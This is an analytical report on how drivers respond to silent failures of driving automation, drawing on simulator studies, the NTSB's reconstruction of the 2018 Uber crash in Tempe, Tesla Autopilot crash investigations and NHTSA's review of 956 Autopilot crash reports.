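A steering failure can be harder to notice than a visible obstacle in the lane, because the only clue may be that the car is moving slowly towards the edge of the road. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied how drivers respond to such failures in a simulator. In each 15-second trial, the car drove itself into a bend and then began to turn slightly too much or too little. Drivers had to keep it on the road, and they took control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

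The severity of a failure was defined as the time the car would take to reach the edge of its lane if the driver did nothing. Drivers took longer to respond to gentler failures, and their response times varied more. Earlier experiments had found takeover times of about one to two seconds when the need to steer was urgent and obvious.

Drivers took over before the end of 85.6% of the trials that Mole and colleagues analysed. In some of the other trials, the fault was so slight that the car was still safely in its lane at the end, so not all of them count as missed failures. Even so, the model that Mole and colleagues built from these responses predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. The drivers were also unusually well prepared, because a fault occurred in every trial and their main task was to watch for it.

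A second task slows drivers further. Mole and colleagues found that listening for particular letters and counting them affected how drivers responded. Louw, Kuo and Romano (2019) studied non-driving-related tasks (NDRTs) in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that work, drivers doing such tasks responded more slowly to an unannounced lane-keeping failure and strayed out of their lane more.

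Failures of adaptive cruise control to brake help explain why a driver might watch a hazard and wait. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which the lead car braked and the driver's adaptive cruise control failed to respond, without warning. Those drivers braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic.

One explanation concerns looming, the growth of an object's image as the car approaches it. Drivers usually brake once looming becomes strong enough. But drivers using adaptive cruise control have often seen the lead car loom briefly before the system slowed their car. They therefore expect some looming and recognize a failure only when it exceeds that amount, which leaves them less time to respond. Another possibility is that monitoring makes drivers less alert, so they react more slowly to the same visual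 evidence. The Gothenburg drivers' remarks fit the first explanation better, but the timings alone do not rule out the second.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also measured looking and acting separately. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, with hands-off automation than when driving manually. The study found only one isolated effect of automation on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and that effect may have been due to chance. If so, most of the delay arose between seeing the hazard and responding to it.

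Drivers can also fail to respond to an automation failure because it seems harmless. In a 2016 experiment by de Winter, Stanton and two co-authors, participants responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking lead car, but often failed to react when the automation failed at low speed. Zhang and colleagues report that participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for the stop sign. The same people could therefore seem very quick or quite unresponsive, depending on how clearly the event called for action. But a slow-moving car is less dangerous, so this experiment is weaker evidence about fatal crashes than the Gothenburg obstacle experiment.

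More recent research has tested displays that could make an unannounced failure visible. Wang and colleagues gave 48 drivers, aged 23 to 42, six failures each in a simulator, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Some drivers saw coloured boxes projected around every object the car had detected, some saw the car's planned path, and others saw both or neither. When the car missed a hazard, the hazard had no box around it or the path ran straight through it. The displays appear to have improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. The boxes increased awareness the most, and the planned path increased trust the most. It is doubtful that greater trust is a benefit here, because every driver who crashed in Gothenburg trusted the car highly.

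### Staged hazards and private drives

People who drive into an inflatable car on a test track might not do the same on a motorway. Victor and colleagues concede that their drivers knew they were in a study, had test leaders in the car and met no other traffic. Some of those who hit the rubbish bag said that the test was controlled and that a collision would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five said they had chosen not to intervene. They may have trusted the experimenters as much as the car, and Volvo employees may also have an unusually high opinion of Volvo's cars. These factors could have raised the number of crashes.

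The drivers using adaptive cruise control were also Volvo employees on a closed track with test staff in the back, and all 15 steered around the inflatable car. The artificial setting evidently did not make people indifferent to hitting it. However, these drivers were responsible for steering throughout, so the comparison does not rule out that people in the more automated car expected the test staff to have arranged for it to stop.

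Other features of the experiments should have made crashes less likely than in private driving. The drivers had half an hour to get used to the automation, whereas an owner may have months. They received reminders within seconds of looking away, and most had recently been taught that the car could miss obstacles. In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), experimenters warned drivers more bluntly that the automation might cause collisions, giving them a reason to expect trouble that a driver on the way home from work doesn't have. The automation then steered towards a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial.

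Besides posing no danger, simulators lack motion cues, which can change how people respond, as Pipkorn (2022) notes in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*. This problem does not apply to the Gothenburg work, where drivers felt a real car moving towards a solid-looking object.

The biases run in both directions and nobody has measured their size, so 28% is not a usable estimate of how often owners would fail to avoid an obstacle. The objections do not overturn the finding that some awake, trained drivers look straight at a hazard and leave the car to deal with it. An experimenter can reproduce that failure in half an hour without giving the driver a phone or a takeover request.

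## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, second by second

The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was looking down until about a second before the impact, whereas nearly all the Gothenburg drivers who hit the obstacle were facing it. The NTSB's findings show where she was looking and the car's decisions second by second.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was working alone on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was on her second lap of an 11-mile test route she had driven more than 70 times with the automation on. The car was in the right-hand lane of a road with a 45 mph limit when Elaine Herzberg, pushing a bicycle, began to cross from the left where there was no crosswalk.

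### What the car did

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Leaves a curve; predicts a vehicle travelling in the next lane | Looking down |
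| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassifies her as a stationary bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Recognises an emergency; holds back from braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | 43 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert; plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Automation switches off | Starts to steer left |
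| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Under manual control | Brakes |

Herzberg was about 350 feet (107 metres) away when the radar detected her. The software then had more than four seconds to determine that she was walking into the car's path. It failed because it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were, and because each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the earlier positions that showed she was moving sideways. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

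The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber called this delay "action suppression". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the car as alerting the operator during that second, but the NTSB found that it gave no alert.

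After the one-second delay, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. In an emergency like this one, the operator would therefore hear an alert only after the software had determined that braking within its limit could not prevent the crash. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car covered about 3.6 metres in that time.

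The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph before the impact, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn. The NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun before Vasquez took the wheel.

The car was a Volvo XC90, sold with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking would have started at 1.4 seconds. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash on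 a closed course with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Where the operator was looking

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. For 34% of that time, nearly 11 minutes, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. At the speed limit, a car covers more than 500 metres in 26.5 seconds.

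In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one began about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds. A glance that long was not unusual for the trip, since she had looked down for longer earlier in that period without crashing.

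When the safety driver looked up, the car was roughly 18 metres from the point of impact and needed about 20 metres to stop, so even immediate full braking would not have stopped it in time. By the time she began to steer, the car was about 35 centimetres from Herzberg.

### How long an attentive operator would have had

The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was still in a gentle curve that led under a motorway bridge. The NTSB cited research showing that drivers in a curve do not usually look outside the travel lanes, so even an attentive operator might have missed her at that point. At 3.9 seconds the car came out of the curve, 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact, just as Herzberg entered the lane beside it. Anyone scanning the road ahead normally would then have had her in view.

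The NTSB next allowed for the time needed to stop. Police tests on the same road showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared), enough to stop it from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. To stop short of Herzberg, an operator had to start braking within 3.5 seconds of the radar detection, or within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. The NTSB concluded from these figures that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

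Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, made a similar calculation in the criminal case against her. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they subtracted 2.1 seconds from 3.9, leaving her 1.8 seconds to see Herzberg, understand the danger and react. They also stressed that the NTSB wrote only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time.

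Subtracting the stopping time in this way understates the time available, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The response margin is about 2.6 seconds from the end of the curve. The car also didn't have to stop completely, because in most of Volvo's simulations, braking that began only 1.4 seconds before impact slowed it enough for Herzberg to walk clear.

The estimate is therefore conservative about braking but less so about perception, because it assumes that an attentive operator would have noticed a person in dark clothes at night soon after she came into view.

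### How dark the road was

The first evidence the public saw was video from the car's forward-facing camera, in which Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact, starting with her white shoes. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* (2018), Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, speculated from the footage that neither a human nor an automated driver could have prevented the collision.

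The camera recorded less than a person would have seen. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour in the days after the crash and found visibility considerably better than in the video. Five of the six street lights in the area were working, including the two closest to the point of impact. In the police re-enactment, the officer driving could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

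An operator at normal speed would probably have noticed Herzberg later than that. The officer was driving at 5 mph and testing whether the colleague was visible. Herzberg's bicycle had no side reflectors, and she was crossing where there were signs against it. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, a human-factors critique of the investigations, calls the police work on sight distance and reaction time badly flawed. Even so, at the shorter end of the NTSB's estimate, an operator would have needed to notice Herzberg from 243 feet, less than 40% of the distance in the re-enactment.

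Uber's operators also had reason to expect pedestrians to cross as Herzberg did. Uber trained them to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Vasquez and other operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. Kratter and Morrison write that Vasquez had never met one on this loop. Both accounts could be true, because Uber tested on several routes.

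### What the operator was looking at

Vasquez first told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat. She said she had been using the tablet on which operators logged the car's behaviour. But according to the tablet's records, she did not touch it after switching the automation back on 19 minutes before the crash.

Police obtained Hulu records showing that the safety driver's account had played the talent show *The Voice* for about 42 minutes, until roughly the time of the collision. Sperling (2018) reported in *Fortune* that, according to police, she appeared to smirk or laugh at times while looking down in the cabin video.

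Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later gave a different explanation. They say she was only listening to the programme through the car's speakers, as Uber allowed, and was looking at her work phone to follow Uber's messages on Slack, as Uber required. Their argument depends on the colours of two phone cases. They write that the cabin video shows her placing a black-cased phone near her right knee, where she kept looking during the trip. Police found Hulu on her other phone, which had a gold case. She picked up that phone after the crash from what appears to be the passenger seat.

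If her lawyers have identified the phones correctly, the NTSB was wrong to say that her personal phone distracted her. But they were arguing her case, and their version conflicts with her own first account of where the phones were. They also have no record of Slack messages from that evening, and say they believe the software police used at the time could not detect them. She could have smirked at a programme she was only listening to, so the smirk does not show that she was watching.

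The dispute never went to trial. Prosecutors had charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her eyes were off the road for the same five seconds on either account, but the difference matters for blame, because if she was reading work messages, her employer had helped to create the distraction.

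### One operator and unwatched video

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made logging simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Vasquez began training as the person who logged events and started working alone less than five months before the crash.

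The NTSB concluded that using one person per car instead of two removed a safeguard. A second person could have spotted a hazard, and their presence would have reminded the operator to pay attention. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. An Uber spokesman had told *The New York Times*, in an article that Kratter and Morrison quote, that the second person was there purely for data and not for safety. But when Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and had the second one monitor the road too.

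Uber also had cabin video that could have shown whether operators were watching the road, but managers seldom reviewed it, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing wrong. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phone use. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched video of Vasquez before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Without a review of her earlier trips, no one can say whether she usually looked down as much as she did that night. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor.

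Some Uber staff had anticipated the problem. Green, citing an article by Lauren Smiley in *Wired*, writes that employees had proposed random checks of the video. A few days before the crash, a supervisor urged the company to bring back the second person because cars with a lone operator were often returning damaged.

The NTSB attributed Vasquez's long glances to automation complacency, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective measures against it.

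### Whether the operator was the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accepts most of the analysis behind this statement but calls the conclusion astonishing. He thinks it treats a predictable effect of the job as a personal failing. He argues that nobody could watch the same monotonous road with full attention for 73 laps. Uber had the time, knowledge and resources to plan for that, whereas Vasquez had at most a few seconds.

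The most relevant evidence for his view is a 2020 simulator experiment by Fu, Johns and colleagues, which Green summarises in *Death By Uber 3*. Participants supervised a car that was supposed to detect pedestrians stepping into the road. When the car sometimes missed one, participants stayed alert, braked quickly and avoided the collision. When it missed only the last pedestrian, most participants hit that pedestrian. Vasquez's experience was closer to the second condition, although her sessions were far longer and she had training in the car's limitations.

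Green also argues that supervisors respond late even when they are looking ahead. In a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson, a vehicle approached from the left and entered the driver's lane three seconds later. People driving manually responded after about 0.9 seconds, compared with about 2.4 seconds for people supervising automation. An operator who took 2.4 seconds from the end of the curve in Tempe would have missed the NTSB's 1.9-second limit, though she could still have slowed the car before the impact.

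The gaze record covers the whole trip, so the evidence that Vasquez was not monitoring the road does not depend on the collision. This partly answers the objection that investigators infer "complacency" from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. But the record cannot show why she looked down, and calling it complacency does not rule out other reasons, such as a requirement to read messages.

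The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame. It describes humans as very poor at monitoring automation and calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency. Yet it also regarded her 26.5-second glance as deliberate and as a failure to perform her primary task. Its estimate of two to four seconds connects that failure to Herzberg's death, because it implies that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added that Vasquez knew the rules prohibited phone use, but he too attributed her behaviour to complacency after 73 successful trips.

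Green goes too far in concluding that the safety driver looking away had no effect on the outcome. In his preceding essay, he concedes that her chances of avoiding the crash, which he considers very low, would have been higher if she had been watching the road. Her task was constant supervision, yet he also argues that she could expect a timely takeover request, as in a Level 3 car.

He is more persuasive about prevention. Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones, even though it checked infrequently, so the problem was not limited to Vasquez. Replacing her with another lone operator, under the same rules and with the same unwatched camera, would have barely changed the risk.

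### An alert too late to matter

The Tempe crash yields no takeover time in the laboratory sense, because the only alert sounded too late for any response to prevent the collision. Vasquez began to steer 0.18 seconds after the alert, but she had looked up about 0.8 seconds before it and was almost certainly reacting to the sight of Herzberg. Her 0.18 seconds therefore can't be compared with the average takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' collection, the quickest of which is almost four times as long.

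The operator's response time varies greatly depending on when the measurement starts. She steered about one second after looking up, 1.18 seconds after the software recognised the emergency, 3.88 seconds after the end of the curve and 5.58 seconds after the radar detection. The two longest intervals mainly reflect when her last glance down began and ended. Had she looked up two seconds sooner and reacted just as quickly, both would have been about two seconds shorter.

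About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the car alerted Vasquez that its automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That is close to the laboratory average of 2.72 seconds, even though she spent a third of the trip looking down. A single takeover is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think she was unusually slow to respond to an alert.

Volvo's warning, had it not been disabled, would have given her 2.5 seconds' notice. If she had again taken three seconds to act, she would have been too late, and avoiding the crash would have depended on the automatic brakes.

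## Tesla Autopilot crashes: single investigations and the federal review of 956 reports

Autopilot is Tesla's name for adaptive cruise control and automatic steering working together. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. Uber trained and paid its test-car operator to do the same task, but Tesla owners usually have no training for it. The NTSB has reconstructed a few Autopilot crashes in detail, and NHTSA has sorted 956 crash reports with much less information about each.

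### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which tore off the roof and killed the driver.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time, the car detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. His last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. He did not brake or steer after that.

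He had responded to prompts earlier in the trip. When the car had not detected his hands for some time, it displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel. If he did not respond, it sounded a chime and then a louder one. He received the message seven times and the first chime six times, but never the louder chime. He also touched the wheel seven times, which suggests that he usually did so because of a prompt. But the prompts ran on a timer and were not triggered by hazards. Above 45 mph, the message appeared after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, and at its final speed the car covered about two kilometres a minute.

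The driver got no warning about the lorry, so this was an unannounced failure. The collision warning and automatic brakes were on and worked as designed. Tesla had built them to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane, and they did not detect a trailer crossing the road.

It is harder to say how long he could have seen the danger. A crest in the road limited the view to 1,132 feet (345 metres), which a car at 74 mph covers in 10.4 seconds. A witness driving behind the lorry saw the Tesla come over the crest before the lorry began to turn, so for part of that time the lorry was only a vehicle in a turning lane, which drivers routinely pass without braking. If it had been blocking the road for the full 10.4 seconds, the response margin would have been more than eight seconds.

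The lorry's engine computer might have helped to time the turn, but it lost data when someone moved the lorry the next day. American road-design guidelines allow a gap of 8.2 seconds for a lorry of that type to turn across two lanes. The car struck the lorry nearly two-thirds of the way along its length, so the lorry had probably been turning for several seconds. If the turn became obvious five seconds before impact, the response margin was about 2.9 seconds. The NTSB concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

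The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the lorry driver's failure to give way. It also cited the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation, and said that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. Investigators could not establish why the Tesla driver was inattentive. They found no sign that he had been using his phone or laptops, but damage made the results inconclusive for the phone and one of the laptops.

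### Why torque shows hands and not eyes

The car "detected hands" by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. The weight of a resting hand is enough to register. Torque can be a misleading sign of attention, because a driver may rest one hand on the wheel while reading a message, or watch the road with both hands in their lap.

The sensor can also miss a hand that is on the wheel. A Tesla driver who crashed in Culver City, California, told investigators that he had kept a light touch on the wheel, yet his car had detected no torque for more than three and a half minutes. His account may have been self-serving, but a light touch that does not pull the wheel to either side may well go undetected. The driver in Williston therefore had his hands on the wheel for at least 25 seconds, but this figure does not measure how long he watched the road.

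The NTSB called steering-wheel torque a poor substitute for measuring attention because driving is mainly a visual task. The Gothenburg results support this, since reminders to keep hands on the wheel did not reduce the number of crashes.

After Williston, Tesla shortened the interval before the first message. Above 45 mph, it became three minutes when following another vehicle and two minutes on an open road. A driver who received three warnings lost automatic steering for an hour or until restarting the car. A United Nations rule for Europe, due to take effect in 2018, required a first warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, which is still longer than the 10.4-second approach in Williston. A hands-off timer can discourage drivers from habitually letting go of the wheel, but a driver who looks away at the wrong moment may crash before the timer runs out.

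### Culver City and Delray Beach

In January 2018, the Culver City driver's Model S hit a parked fire truck at 31 mph in heavy morning traffic. The driver reported no injuries. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reports that the driver used Autopilot for 29 minutes 4 seconds of a 66-minute trip, with hands detected on the steering wheel for 78 seconds. The last continuous use of Autopilot began 13 minutes 48 seconds before the crash. The car detected no torque on the wheel in the final 3 minutes 41 seconds, during which its speed fell below 25 mph. In slow traffic, the software waited ten minutes before prompting the driver.

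The fire truck stood diagonally across the carpool lane with its emergency lights on. The Tesla was approaching it at about 21 mph behind a large vehicle, which moved into the next lane three to four seconds before the impact. Autopilot then detected nothing ahead and accelerated towards the 80 mph the driver had set. The collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes did not engage.

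The formula for response margin assumes a constant speed, but the same reasoning applies to a car that is speeding up. To stop in time with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the driver had to start braking about 0.8 seconds before impact. That leaves a margin of roughly 2.2 to 3.2 seconds after the fire truck came into view. The scene is very similar to the one staged in Gothenburg. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

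The driver said he saw the vehicle in front change lanes but never saw the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. A witness in the next lane thought the driver was looking down at a phone or similar device. Phone records ruled out calls and texts but could not show whether he was using an app. He had owned the car for about six months and considered Autopilot reliable.

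In Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at about 68 mph in a 55 mph zone hit the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Claims Journal (2019), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, wrote that he had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for just under eight seconds. Neither he nor the car took evasive action. Levin (2019), in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot*, reported that his hands were off the wheel, but a lack of steering torque does not establish that.

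Those findings do not include how long the hazard was visible. Leftlane News' *NTSB confirms Autopilot active during fatal Tesla Model 3 accident in March* quotes the agency as saying that video showed the lorry slowing as it crossed and blocking the Tesla's path. In its later report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB treats Delray Beach, like Williston and Culver City, as a crash in which the hazard was obvious and an attentive driver would have had time to react.

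| | Williston | Culver City | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74 mph | 31 mph | About 68 mph |
| Autopilot last switched on | 6.2 minutes before | 13 minutes 48 seconds before | About 10 seconds before |
| No sign of the driver's hands | Final 1 minute 51 seconds | Final 3 minutes 41 seconds | Final 8 seconds, nearly |
| Hazard-visible time | Up to 10.4 seconds | 3 to 4 seconds | No figure |
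| Driver's braking or steering | None | None | None |

The driver in the Delray Beach crash was still driving the car himself ten seconds before the impact, so the crash does not fit the usual account of attention fading over a long automated drive. The torque record is almost no evidence of what he was doing, because an attentive driver who has just switched on automatic steering could easily leave the wheel alone for eight seconds. He may have switched Autopilot on to do something else, or he may have trusted it because of earlier trips.

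These three drivers have no takeover times because none of them responded. The records also don't show whether each driver was looking away or, like some of the Gothenburg volunteers, looking ahead and waiting for the car to act. The evidence is clearer for a 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, where the NTSB found that the driver was playing a game on his phone with the automation on. The NTSB cites the case as a clear example of intentional misuse.

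### How NHTSA sorted the reports

Four selected cases cannot show what Autopilot crashes are usually like. NHTSA's much broader review grew out of an inquiry into Teslas that had struck emergency vehicles. By the time the review closed on 25 April 2024, the agency had examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) divides the 956 reports into two groups. Analysts assessed 446 crashes from between early 2018 and August 2022 in detail, using video from the cars, event data recorders and automation logs. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some of the crashes.

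| Type of crash | Detailed group | Later group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Loss of grip, often on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| Set aside | 195 | 294 | 489 |
| All | 446 | 510 | 956 |

NHTSA set aside just over half of the 956 reports it examined. In 165 of them another vehicle was at fault, in 131 there was too little information, and in 81 Autopilot was not fully engaged or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry. Another 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla system, and 37 were classed as "other". NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) bases its conclusions on the remaining 467.

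The 211 frontal crashes are the most relevant to takeover time. They were also the most deadly, with 14 people killed in 13 of them. Typically, the car encountered something it could not handle, and neither the car nor the driver reacted properly.

In the accidental switch-offs, the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to override the automatic steering, but the cruise control kept the car moving at its set speed. Some drivers apparently did not realise that they now had to steer, and the car drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes in the detailed group, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. An experiment that measures takeover time by the first wheel turn beyond two degrees might record such an override as a successful takeover, even if the driver did not realise they had taken over.

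### How long the hazards were visible

NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed group to estimate the hazard-visible time, measured from when the hazard would have become visible to an attentive driver.

| Hazard-visible time | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

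The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with usable data, or 54%. Another 34 frontal crashes lacked usable data. The share of all 143 would be between 41%, if the hazard was visible for less than five seconds in all 34, and 65%, if it was visible for at least five seconds in all of them.

The response margins were shorter than the time the hazards were visible. At 67 mph, a hazard visible for five seconds leaves a margin of about three seconds. NHTSA does not list the vehicles' speeds, so the margins for individual crashes are unknown.

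It is also uncertain when something becomes a hazard. A car stopped in the lane is a hazard as soon as a driver can see that it is stationary, but the Williston lorry was visible before it was dangerous. If analysts started counting when such a vehicle first came into view, some of the longer times are overestimates. It is unclear from the published description whether they did.

In one of NHTSA's examples, from July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway, much as in the Williston crash seven years earlier. In another, from March 2023, a Model Y in North Carolina hit a child who had just got off a school bus. NHTSA considered both hazards visible to an attentive driver. But a pedestrian may step out suddenly, and in the school bus case the agency said only that the driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

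### How late the drivers responded

NHTSA could determine what the driver did in 135 incidents from event data recorders and vehicle logs. The driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all in 82% of these incidents, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

NHTSA does not say how much those two groups overlap, but their sizes imply that at least 60% of drivers belong to both, meaning that they neither braked nor steered until the final second, if at all. Between 22% and 40% braked or steered at least a second before impact. Some of those drivers probably looked up with a little time left and acted too late, as one would expect if laboratory takeover times were too short for ordinary drivers.

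The figures also combine drivers who never responded with drivers who responded in the last second. Uber's operator in Tempe, who began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, would count in the same group as the Williston driver, who did nothing. These are different outcomes for a study of takeovers, because the Uber operator noticed the hazard and the Williston driver may never have seen it. A late response can also affect the injuries, because a car braking at 8 metres per second squared loses about 18 mph in one second.

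The published figures do not show how drivers responded when the hazard had been visible for a long time, which would be most useful to know. The visibility table covers 109 crashes, the response figures cover 135, and NHTSA does not explain how the two sets are related. Multiplying 54% by 82% would be a mistake, because drivers with more time may have been more likely to brake early.

If all 135 incidents come from the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed group, which seems likely but is not certain, at most eight of the 59 crashes with five seconds or more of visibility lack response data. That leaves at least 51. Only about 24 of the 135 drivers braked a second or more before impact. Even if all 24 were among those 51, at least about 27 drivers had a hazard in view for five seconds or longer and did not brake until the last second, if at all. Some of them may have steered.

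Drivers who took that long either were not looking or did not think it was up to them to respond to what they saw. Unlike the records from the two Ford crashes, the NHTSA tables contain no gaze data to distinguish between these explanations. The agency did find that the drivers had satisfied Tesla's prompts and met its requirements for engagement at the time.

### What a collection of crashes leaves out

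NHTSA looked only at crashes, so its data exclude drivers who braked in time to avoid one. The 82% figure is therefore not the share of Autopilot users who fail to brake for a hazard.

Suppose that cars on Autopilot approach 10,000 stationary obstacles without detecting them. Whether drivers fail to respond properly and crash ten times or 1,000 times, investigators could find that about 82% of those who crashed had braked late or not at all. That percentage is therefore compatible with such failures being very rare or common. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often drivers avoided the obstacle, or at least how often they look away without crashing, which requires observing everyday driving.

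This problem affects the visibility figures less. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight of the 109 crashes. If drivers always watched the road, a hazard in plain view for ten seconds would hardly ever lead to a crash, and most of the crashes on file would involve hazards that appeared at the last moment. Selecting only crashes could not easily produce the observed result unless many of the drivers failed to respond to hazards they could have seen.

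Still, the tables do not show that Autopilot caused the failure. People driving manually also run into stopped vehicles that were visible for a long time, because they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. NHTSA did not publish the same figures for Tesla crashes with Autopilot off. If hazards in those crashes were visible for just as long, Autopilot would be a less convincing explanation.

The files also omit some kinds of crashes more often than others. Tesla learns of most crashes from data sent by the car, which needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna. It mostly receives these data when the crash sets off an airbag or another explosive safety device. According to NHTSA, only 18% of crashes reported to police in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. A driver who brakes late but hard may reduce the impact enough that no airbag inflates, which makes the crash less likely to reach the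 files. The share of drivers who did not brake would therefore be higher in the files than among all Autopilot crashes.

A severe impact does not always trigger the airbags. In the Williston crash, they inflated only when the car hit a utility pole, 8.4 seconds after it went under the trailer.

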